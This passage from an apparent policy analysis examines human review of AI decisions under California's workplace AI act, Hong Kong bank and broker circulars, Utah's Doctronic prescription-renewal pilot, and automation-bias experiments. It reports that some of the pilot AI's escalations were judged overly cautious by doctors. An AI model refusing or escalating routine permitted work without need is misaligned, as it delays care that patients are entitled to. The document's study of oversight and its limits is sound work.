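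The line between sole and primary reliance matters less than it seems, because an employer that corroborates properly is no longer relying on the system alone. The line between primary and lesser reliance matters much more, because an employer that relies on a score heavily but not primarily has no duty under the Act to corroborate it, send a notice or describe the data.

Suppose the warehouse software flags 30 of 900 workers each month. A manager reads those 30 workers' files and dismisses five, citing lateness or poor work. He can truthfully say he relied on the files. But some of the other 870 workers may have been late just as often, and he never opened their files because the software hadn't flagged them. Asking whether the five would have lost their jobs without the flag would catch this case, but asking which document the manager cited would not.

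The Act requires the notice to state both that the employer primarily relied on the system and that a human corroborated the output, so lawmakers evidently expected both to be true of the same decision. This counts against an argument that employers may also borrow from the US hiring memo, under which an official's independent review can mean that an AI output is not a "principal basis" for the decision. A Californian employer could claim that because a reviewer had corroborated the score from the personnel file, it had relied primarily on the file and owed the worker no notice. On the Act's wording, however, a proper review leaves the worker's rights intact, whereas under the GDPR it takes the decision outside the rule on "solely automated" decisions.

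### Who is left out

The Act protects employees of private companies and of most public bodies, including cities and school districts. It covers the University of California only if the university's governing board agrees.

Independent contractors are the largest group left out. CalChamber opposed covering them in SB 7, arguing that this would treat contractors as employees and make them more expensive for small firms to use, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. Uber and Lyft opposed SB 947 while it still covered deactivation. Drivers are especially exposed to automated dismissal, since an app can end their work by closing their account. A driver could claim to really be an employee, but would have to win that argument before the Act helped. The state's privacy regulations may give contractors some information about automated decisions, as Newsom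 noted in his veto message.

A union contract can waive the Act's protection for the employees it covers if it does so explicitly, sets pay and working conditions, and provides "protection from algorithmic management", a phrase the Act doesn't define. A union could use this to replace the statutory review with a stronger one, though a weak union might accept a weaker one. The Act also exempts systems that employers need to comply with certain federal laws or contracts on aircraft development, defence and space.

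### Enforcement

The Labor Commissioner, who enforces the state's employment laws, may investigate, order temporary relief, issue citations and sue. Public prosecutors may also sue, and both can seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees. The Act gives employees no direct right to sue. According to the National Law Review commentary, they may try to use California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees pursue some labour violations on behalf of themselves and their colleagues.

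The provision on the burden of proof is the most useful one for an investigator. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it complied with the rules. The Act doesn't require a record of the review, but an employer without one will struggle to prove that the review took place. Another commentary in the National Law Review (2026) advises employers to document the data and the other factors the reviewer considered.

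This provision appears to contain a drafting error. It applies once an automated system has been shown to have made "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", which keeps the deleted category of deactivation and omits termination. The rest of the sentence refers to termination, so a court would probably read the provision as covering dismissals, but an employer could argue that it doesn't.

The bigger difficulty is finding out that a system was used. An employer that decides it didn't primarily rely on a score sends no notice, so the worker may never learn that there was a score. The Commissioner's office probably can't look for many such cases itself among California's nearly 17 million wage and salary earners. It estimated that SB 7 would cost a minimum of about $570,000 a year after the first year, and warned that it would need more money if it received "more than a few dozen" complaints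 annually.

The basic penalty is also small, at $500. If a careful review takes 45 minutes of a manager's time at $60 an hour, it costs $45. An employer that cared only about a single penalty would save money by skipping the review whenever the chance of being caught was below 9%. Punitive damages and legal fees could make skipping it far more expensive, but only if the Commissioner or a prosecutor took the employer to court.

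## Hong Kong banks and brokers: human review of customer-facing AI

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which regulates banks, ties its clearest request for human review to the early stage of using a system. It made the request in an August 2024 circular on generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images or other content. Three months later, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which regulates brokers and fund managers, issued a circular that ties review to the risk of the use.

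### What the HKMA asks of banks

The HKMA's *Consumer Protection in respect of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers customer-facing uses such as chatbots, targeted marketing and robo-advisers, which recommend investments automatically. Few banks were using generative AI in these ways at the time. Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Monetary Authority Issues Guidance on Gen-AI Use in Customer-Facing Applications* (2024) cites an HKMA survey in which 39% of banks had adopted generative AI or planned to. Most of the uses they reported were internal, such as translation and coding.

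Under the circular, a bank's board and senior management remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions. They should clearly define the scope of each customer-facing application to prevent other uses. They should also validate the model and keep a human in the loop, especially in the early stage of deployment.

The HKMA describes this as a human retaining control in the decision-making process, to ensure that outputs are accurate and not misleading. That is looser than requiring a person to approve each output. A bank clearly complies if its staff read every reply before the customer sees it. I doubt it is enough for staff to only read the day's conversations each evening, because customers may already have acted on a wrong reply.

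The reviewer also has to look for omissions. The HKMA counts outputs that lack important information as hallucinations, along with false ones. For example, a chatbot would be hallucinating if it correctly quoted a savings rate of 4% but left out that the rate lasts only three months.

During the early stage, banks should also, "as far as practicable", let customers opt out of generative AI and ask for human intervention in its decisions. A bank that can't offer an opt-out should let customers request a review of the decision, and the HKMA will accept other measures with the same effect. The duty to tell customers about the AI, its purpose and its limitations is not limited to the early stage.

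The HKMA's 2024 principles don't set qualifications for reviewers, a minimum time for each review or a penalty for skipping one, and they don't require banks to keep a record of reviews. But Raymond Chan, the HKMA's head of enforcement, said the regulator would never accept a bank's excuse that a machine had caused a problem with its internal controls, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026).

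### What ends the early stage?

The circular sets no test, period or error rate for ending the early stage, so each bank has to decide when it ends. The SRA also has not publicly said how long Garfield's early phase will last, whereas Utah set numerical thresholds for reducing the review of AI prescription renewals.

The HKMA does not make clear whether it means an early stage for the whole banking sector or for each application. It describes the sector's adoption of generative AI as at an early stage, but it ties human review to the early stage of "deploying customer-facing GenAI applications". The more natural reading is that each application has its own early stage. A bank that launches a second chatbot in 2027 would then need to review the second one's replies closely, even if the first had worked well for two years.

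Replacing the model behind an existing chatbot raises the same problem. The bank's record of the old model's mistakes is weak evidence about the new one's, even if the bank regards the change as routine maintenance. It would be sensible to start the early stage again.

The words "in particular" also suggest that human control may still be necessary later. The HKMA expects banks to match their safeguards to the risk, so a bank would have a weak defence if it stopped checking its chatbot's investment advice because the chatbot had been in use for a year.

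A bank could set its own test. If staff check 300 randomly chosen replies and find no serious error, the bank can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all replies contain one. At 10,000 replies a month, that could still mean almost 100 serious errors. The bank might accept this for questions about branches, but for questions about investments it might want staff to check 3,000 replies and find no serious error, which would reduce the maximum to about ten a month at the same confidence level.

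This arithmetic works only if the staff notice the errors, so the bank should first have a second person check some of the same replies without seeing the first person's verdict.

### Why the SFC treats investment advice as high-risk

The SFC's circular took effect immediately on 12 November 2024. The uses it mentions include summaries, research reports and chatbots that answer clients' enquiries, according to Clifford Chance's *SFC's Circular to licensed corporations* (2024). The circular applies to "licensed corporations", which Debevoise's *Helpful Guidance on Managing AI-Related Cybersecurity Risks from Hong Kong's SFC* (2024) describes as generally securities and futures firms such as asset managers and hedge funds. It also covers third-party products, such as a chatbot that a firm buys from a software company.

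Firms may adjust most safeguards to the importance and risk of the use. But according to IQ-EQ's *Use of generative AI language models by financial institutions*, the SFC classes investment recommendations, advice and research as high-risk because inaccurate outputs could cause harm. If a chatbot tells a client that a volatile fund is low-risk, she may put her retirement savings into it and discover the mistake only after the price has fallen, which is worse than wasting a journey because it gave her the wrong closing time.

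High-risk uses need additional safeguards, and MinterEllison's *SFC Stresses the Importance of Human Oversight in Using AI* identifies human oversight as the circular's main message about these uses. The SFC expects a human in the loop to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user, and this review does not end after an initial period.

Hong Kong's ordinary conduct rules already require advisers to ensure that a recommendation suits the client, so anyone reviewing a chatbot's recommendation needs the client's file as well as the product's documents. Suppose a chatbot recommends a bond fund with a five-year horizon and gives its fees, past returns and risk rating correctly. A reviewer with only the fund's documents would approve the message, but the fund is a poor choice if the client needs her money for a flat next year.

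The same advice can face different review requirements under the two circulars. Banks aren't licensed corporations, so a bank that recommends funds through its own chatbot would first consult the HKMA's circular, while a brokerage in the same group would have to follow the SFC's. Under the circulars, only the bank could decide for itself when to stop reviewing every recommendation. The difference may be smaller in practice, because banks must also recommend suitable products and manage their risks.

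### Two chatbots, message by message

Suppose a bank has one chatbot that answers questions about its branches and another that recommends funds, and a brokerage in the same group also offers the second chatbot to its clients. The table shows the human review that each of four kinds of message would probably need.

| Message | Bank, early stage | Bank, later | Brokerage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Central branch opens at nine on Saturday | Human control, for example through opening hours that staff approved beforehand | The bank decides; a sample should be enough | Probably outside the SFC's circular |
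| This fund charges 1.5% a year | A person checks the reply | The bank decides according to the risk | Safeguards in proportion to the risk; full review if the message is part of a recommendation |
| This fund would suit you | A person checks before the customer sees it | No express duty to check each message, but the risk favours continuing | A person checks before the client sees it |
| The branch chatbot replies to a customer who asks whether to buy a fund | Outside its scope; it should pass her to an adviser | The same | Not offered |

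If staff had to approve each chatbot reply about a branch's opening hours, the chatbot would be pointless, because customers won't wait ten minutes to learn whether the bank is open. Staff could instead approve the list of hours in advance and restrict the chatbot to it. It is debatable whether this counts as having a human in the loop, but staff would control the facts that customers receive, and a mistake would do little harm.

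The fund chatbot would be closer to a drafting tool for an adviser. If she needs six minutes to compare each recommendation with the client's circumstances and the fund's documents, she can check 80 in an eight-hour day. The bank could tell customers to expect a reply within the hour and let the chatbot answer simpler questions while they wait.

Sorting the messages is harder than it looks in the table, because one conversation can contain several kinds. A customer might ask what a fund charges, then whether that is cheap, then whether she should switch. The first question can be answered with a fact, but answering the last means giving advice. If the sorting software misclassifies the last question as a request for facts, the recommendation will go out without review. The bank therefore needs to test the sorting as well as the advice.

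### What the sandbox tests can show

The HKMA runs a "sandbox", a controlled environment where banks test generative AI with the regulator's feedback. The first group of trials ran from early to October 2025. The HKMA (2025) then wrote to banks recommending the resulting report for its guidance on evaluating outputs and monitoring systems after launch.

In the second group, 20 banks and 14 technology companies tested 27 uses. The wealth-management chatbots scored above 99 out of 100 for accuracy and relevance, according to The Standard's *HKMA launches ‘ART’ Framework to guide responsible AI use in banking*. The scores are encouraging, but they don't show how often the chatbots were wrong. An average of 99 could mean that most replies had a trivial flaw, or that one in a hundred was completely wrong. High scores for accuracy and relevance also don't establish that a fund suits the customer.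 The HKMA doesn't appear to have said that any score would end the early stage.

The Digital Policy Office's *Accelerating AI innovation second cohort of Gen AI Sandbox* describes how some banks used one AI system to check another's output. Suppose a chatbot drafts 10,000 replies a month and 100 contain a serious error. A checking system that stops 90% of the bad replies and mistakenly stops 5% of the good ones would send 585 to staff. At two minutes per reply, staff would need about 20 hours to review these, compared with 333 hours to review all 10,000. Ten bad replies would still reach customers, and more would if the two systems tended to make the same mistakes.

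Replies that pass automated checking still have no human in the loop. During the early stage, staff would still have to check the other 9,415 replies, which would also show the bank how many errors the checking system misses. After that stage, automated checking could be a good way to direct reviewers' attention.

### New guidance and AI agents

On 15 October 2026 the HKMA published guidance on responsible AI as part of its "ART" (accountability, resilience and trust) framework. The guidance contains nine principles. The framework calls for human oversight throughout an AI system's life, so a bank that stops approving every chatbot message would still need someone to monitor the chatbot and intervene.

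The new guidance replaces the HKMA's general AI principles of 2019, and The Standard mentions no other document being replaced. The 2024 circular builds on separate consumer protection principles, also from 2019. The circular, including its undefined early stage, therefore probably remains in force, though the press reports don't confirm this.

Both regulators are now working on rules for AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps by themselves. In July and August 2026, the SFC surveyed 20 large financial firms and found that 30% used agents and another 25% were piloting them, according to The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026). Use across the industry seems to be lower. A broader study, reported in Zhou's *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (2026), found that 13% of financial institutions had adopted agents.

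Julia Leung, the SFC's chief executive, said in November that human review of every intermediate step is unrealistic. She promised guidance that would preserve human accountability and oversight across the whole workflow. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reports in *梁凤仪：香港金融中介机构应用AI规模及速度日渐提升 将按情况就代理型AI的采用提供额外指引* (2026) that she suggested giving AI agents more autonomy first in low-impact, reversible work, such as back-office processes. Client advice, portfolio decisions and trades would need stricter safeguards.

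In a paper the same month, the HKMA asked for views on how banks should govern agents and assign responsibility for them. Its questions include whether the industry needs a central register of trusted agents or a "know your agent" standard, modelled on banks' identity checks on customers (The Standard, *HKMA unveils four key areas of fintech initiatives*, 2026). Lai (2026) reports in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that the industry welcomed the paper, though smaller banks could struggle with its demands on model governance.

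Further evidence should come from an expanded sandbox that also admits brokers, insurers and pension trustees. Its first 36 projects focus on AI agents, including their use in payments and customer interactions. Technical trials are due to start in late 2026, according to the HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*.

Standard Chartered's regional head of compliance said that staff with professional judgement still do the final review, according to the Hong Kong news site etnet in *【ＡＩ】渣打歡迎「ART」框架的推出，建構安全高效的金融生態圈* (2026). The bank has tested an AI decision-support tool that helps relationship managers understand customers' finances and offer suitable investment ideas.

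Final review is harder when an AI agent has done the earlier work. Suppose an agent reads a customer's risk questionnaire, screens 200 funds, picks one and prepares the order. If it misreads "cannot accept losses" as "can accept losses", the fund will be wrong for the customer even if every later step is correct. An adviser who sees only the final recommendation and a tidy explanation would probably approve it. The adviser needs to read the original questionnaire before the order goes through, but doesn't need to check how the agent screened all 200 funds.

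## Utah's AI prescription renewals: from full review to sampling

Utah and a start-up called Doctronic have set numbers for an "early stage" like the one Hong Kong's banking regulator leaves undefined. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. At first, doctors are to check every renewal before it goes out. In the next stage they are to check every renewal after it goes out, and in the final stage only between 5% and 10% of renewals. Garfield.Law's founder planned a similar progression.

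The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, this is the final version, which the office, Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed in October 2025.

### The rules Utah set aside

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. A 2024 state law allows the AI office and the licensing division to suspend enforcement of such rules for a company that wants to test a product, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Utah calls this conditional waiver "regulatory mitigation".

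The division agreed not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice when Doctronic's AI authorises renewal of a Utah resident's verified prescription. It also relaxed parts of the telehealth law. For example, the AI doesn't have to create a medical record for each patient and make it available to them.

The division also won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI authorised, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is almost the opposite of Elish's moral crumple zone, because the doctor is named but doesn't take the professional blame. The drawback is that once doctors stop checking renewals before they are issued, nobody risks losing a licence over the decision to issue them.

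Privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure laws still apply in full, as does federal law, which Utah cannot waive. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

### Which drugs the AI can renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, including vitamin E, antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

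According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes metformin for diabetes and statins for cholesterol, and the memo explains that blood tests can matter for people taking them. The memo also proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list.

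The memo recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heart rhythms. By November 2026 the state had dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

### From identity check to pharmacy

When a patient asks to renew her prescription for lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, Doctronic must tell her that she is dealing with AI, how her data will be used and where she can complain to the state. She opens a free account and proves her identity through an outside verification company. This check also stops her from collecting extra refills under several accounts.

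She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose, matches the patient's name to her identity and looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If it can't read the label or match the name, the process ends and she gets an email address for technical support. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, her case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

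Next, the AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, recent changes in her health and any laboratory tests that were due. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it recommends renewal, and the pharmacist receives a prescription marked as coming from an AI system. The fee is $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

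The AI must escalate a case to a doctor if it is complex, falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the drug. The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can refer any renewal back to Doctronic's physicians.

Whether the AI escalates a renewal depends largely on what the patient says. If she has started taking ibuprofen every day and forgets to mention it, the AI may have no reason to escalate. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that the system can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can.

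### Three phases, counted by patient

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | AI approval rate, agreement between AI and doctors, successful transmission |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

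Press reports describe the first review threshold differently from the agreement. Becker's says that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class, and *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn* (Nolan, 2026) also describes a count for each category. The agreement refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system", whatever drugs they take.

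With nine classes, the rule as reported in the press would require at least 2,250 reviews before all the drugs on the list moved to the next phase. Counting by patient gives doctors far less experience with each drug. For example, the list has five drugs that prevent blood clots. If one patient in 25 asked for one of these, doctors would have checked renewals for only about ten such patients by the end of Phase One.

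Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes Phase Two as review of a 10% sample, but under the agreement doctors still review every renewal in that phase.

The agreement is much vaguer about what must happen before the next phase starts. It names the benchmarks in the table but sets no pass marks, and it doesn't specify who decides whether Doctronic has passed. Under a literal reading, advance review could end after patient 250 even if doctors had disagreed with the AI half the time. The state reads the agreement more strictly. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) promises that Doctronic will have to demonstrate "consistent safety" before Phase Two, though it gives no figure. The AI office can enforce that promise because it may impose extra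 safeguards or end the agreement at any time.

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase One about seven months after the launch. Doctronic hoped to go fully automated soon, according to an Associated Press report summarised in The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*. Neither the state nor the company seems to have announced a move to Phase Two since then. The agreement's first 12 months ended in October 2026, and it isn't clear whether the state granted the single extension of up to a year that Doctronic could request.

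### Results from the first five months

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Doctors considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 requests, the approximate numbers are as follows.

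| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but the second found renewal appropriate | 43 |
| Neither doctor found renewal appropriate on the information available | 22 |
| AI escalated and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| AI escalated and the doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The rise from 91% to 97% is weaker evidence than it looks because the second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts. This review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed some of the 655 agreed cases, they might have found mistakes that the first doctors missed.

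Doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient didn't mention that she was pregnant, the AI and the doctor could agree and both be wrong.

The reviewers were Doctronic physicians. The state has since begun an independent review but doesn't seem to have published any findings. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is reassuring about the 9%, because doctors often differ over how much information they need.

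Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size, so the 91% is hard to interpret. If doctors reviewed 50 recommendations, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 80% and 96%. With 180 recommendations (72% of 250), the range would narrow to 86–94%.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

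Utah's data sheet calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Under the agreement, the count of 250 doesn't restart after such a change, so patients who tested the cautious version could also count towards the approval of a less cautious one.

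### How much 250 clean cases can prove

If doctors check 250 cases and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.2%. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of finding none in 250 cases is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, so 1.2% is the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence. When no serious errors are found, dividing three by the number of cases checked gives roughly the same limit.

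Doctronic told Nolan that tens of thousands of people might use the system in its first year. A serious error rate of 1.2% would mean 240 serious errors in 20,000 renewals. The real number could be far lower, or zero, but 250 cases without a serious error are too few to show that.

Phase Two would add 1,000 patients. If doctors found no serious error in the combined 1,250 cases, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors would fall substantially, to about 0.24%, or 48 in 20,000 renewals. But by then the AI would have sent those 1,000 patients' renewals to pharmacies without a doctor's approval, so the patients would bear the risk of the test.

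The overall limit is also weak evidence about the error rate for the most dangerous drugs. Ten error-free cases involving blood thinners are compatible with a true error rate of up to 26% for those drugs. Doctors would need to check about 250 patients on blood thinners to establish the 1.2% limit for them. Press reports wrongly suggested that doctors were doing this.

If doctors notice only half of the serious errors, 250 apparently clean cases are compatible with a true rate of about 2.4%.

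### What a 10% sample misses

In Phase Three, doctors would not review most renewals. If the AI made ten harmful errors and doctors checked a random 10% of renewals, the chance of missing all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The agreement also allows a 5% sample, which would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

| Harmful errors | Chance that a 5% sample misses them all | Chance that a 10% sample misses them all |
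|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% |
| 30 | 21% | 4% |

A 10% sample works fairly well against a fault that keeps recurring, because after about 29 errors the doctors would have a 95% chance of having seen at least one. It does little for the individual patient, since on average nine out of ten harmful errors would fall outside the sample. Doctors would also find some errors too late. If they review renewals monthly, a patient with a 30-day supply could have taken most of her pills before anyone looks at her case.

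Doctronic could get more from the same number of reviews by choosing them according to risk. In a month with 1,000 renewals, 40 of them for blood thinners, a random 10% sample would include about four of the 40. Doctors could instead use the same 100 reviews to check all 40 and a random 60 of the other 960. The random 60 would still give them an estimate of the error rate for the other drugs. The agreement requires a "structured sampling approach", which seems to allow this.

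The agreement includes other checks besides sampling. A second AI system is to check every conversation for errors, doctors analyse escalated cases each quarter, and pharmacists may query any renewal. The second system could find errors outside the sample, but it has no more information about the patient than the first.

The $4 renewal fee helps explain why Doctronic wants to reach Phase Three. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and spends three minutes on a review, each review costs $7.50, almost twice the fee. Reviewing only 10% of renewals would lower the average cost to 75 cents per renewal.

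### Reports, breaches and liability

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report on how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor and the AI agreed. The report must also include a random selection of redacted cases and users' complaints. The company must share its benchmarking results with the medical board and submit a final report within 30 days of the agreement's end.

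Doctronic must report harm from a renewal only if it "becomes aware" of it. A patient who goes to hospital with internal bleeding may never tell Doctronic, and the agreement doesn't require the hospital to tell it either. The absence of reported incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a follow-up of every patient would be, particularly in Phase Three.

If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the AI office can ask for more detailed reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan isn't good enough, the agreement becomes void and the licensing division can enforce the ordinary rules again. There is no fixed fine.

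Patients can still sue, because the agreement waives no legal remedy for anyone harmed. In its terms of service, however, Doctronic asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Renewals cost $4 each, so the cap would stay at $200 unless a patient paid for more than 50 in six months.

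The company had meanwhile bought malpractice insurance for the AI, which covered claims that its terms told patients they couldn't make. In May 2026 the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and its slides for the medical board later listed clearer liability terms among the pilot's improvements. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, points out in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't yet decided who is liable for this kind of error, mostly because nobody has brought them a case.

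### The doctors' objections

Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter on 20 April 2026 asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires clinical judgement, because the doctor may need to adjust the dose, check for new interactions or notice that the drug has stopped working. Patients who keep refilling without an assessment could stay on the wrong treatment for years. The board also complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the system went live.

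The state replied the next day that it would not suspend the pilot, because a licensed doctor was reviewing every decision. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The doctor's review is a good reason to continue during Phase One, but it no longer applies once Phase Two begins, and the board was worried about renewals without a doctor. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

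John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Nolan that even a small error rate can harm many people at scale. He was responding to Doctronic's claim that its AI matches doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. That figure comes from a company study of 500 urgent-care cases and refers to treatment plans; the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of cases. Urgent care is a different task from renewing a drug for a chronic condition, so the study is a poor guide to how often renewals will go wrong.

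The inconvenience of renewing a prescription can also be useful, because doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in and check on other problems, as Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) observes. The agreement limits how many times a prescription can be renewed without an in-person or video visit to a clinician, but it leaves the limit for each drug to the accepted standard of care.

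### Access, cost and ordinary refills

The case for the pilot is that many people in Utah struggle to see a doctor. The state's memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults there have no primary care provider, and new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone who can't see a doctor to renew her prescription might stop taking her blood pressure drug. A renewal through the pilot also costs $4, compared with the $39 that Doctronic charges for a video visit.

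Supporters often cite an estimate that about 125,000 people in the United States die each year because they don't take their medication. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. That would be 37,500 deaths if they fall in the same proportion, but his figure includes people who can't afford the drug, so faster renewals wouldn't help everyone in that group. After three months, the state said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

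A stronger reply is that an AI asking eight sets of questions could well be more thorough than two existing ways of handling refills. The state's memo describes clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of refill requests with limited attention to each patient's recent results. In Utah, a pharmacist can also dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval.

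The memo acknowledges that this comparison has limits, since a pharmacist can see the patient and may remember her, and a full medical history matters most in managing a chronic disease. It still advises against requiring access to patients' health records, because that could exclude people with no regular doctor. Instead, it recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and record the reason when they refuse. For blood thinners, it proposes screening questions about bleeding before each refill, with any worrying answer going to a doctor.

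### Tighter terms in later pilots

Utah has used the same sequence of reviews for other companies. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the first 250 cases are counted by request under the agreement with Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric drugs. FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that August AI's refill pilot, announced in October 2026, sorts its drugs by risk and has clearer liability terms and third-party evaluation. HealthDay reports that August AI needs written approval from regulators before it reduces human oversight, a requirement that fills the largest gap in Doctronic's agreement.

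Nolla Health's pilot goes beyond renewals because its AI chooses acne treatments and writes the initial prescriptions. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, then the next 400 patients' within a week or so, and at least 10% each month after that. A physician chosen by the medical board oversees the reviews. Even if the first 100 cases showed no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, which is easier to accept for eight acne creams and gels than for a blood thinner.

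## Do reviewers catch the errors? The experiments

Utah's doctors agreed with most of the AI's prescription renewals, but nobody knows how many errors they missed because the wrong renewals weren't identified beforehand. Experiments can measure this by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers miss. They also test whether people can oversee algorithms effectively at all, which Ben Green doubted in his 2022 analysis of oversight policies. So far he looks more right than wrong, although reviewers do stop some errors and a few remedies seem to help.

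### Doctors given wrong advice by ChatGPT

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out a plan to measure how far doctors defer to a language model's mistakes. The researchers ran the trial between June and August 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) or ordinary medical references. Half the doctors received error-free advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the six patients.

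The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on a rubric for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The first group put the right diagnosis at the top of their list in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%.

These averages understate the harm from wrong advice, because half of the second group's advice was sound. If the whole gap in top diagnoses came from the three flawed cases, the doctors got about 62% of those right, compared with about 90% when the advice was good. Even the 62% may overstate how often doctors overcame wrong advice. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of the correct answers probably came from doctors who never saw the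 error.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether bad advice is worse than none. An earlier simulation with 223 healthcare professionals made that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that correct AI advice made the professionals far more likely to decide accurately, while incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

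Older research on medical images found larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

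| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Many review requirements ask only for a qualified person. A hospital where every reviewer was qualified could have had a catch rate anywhere in the range shown in the right-hand column.

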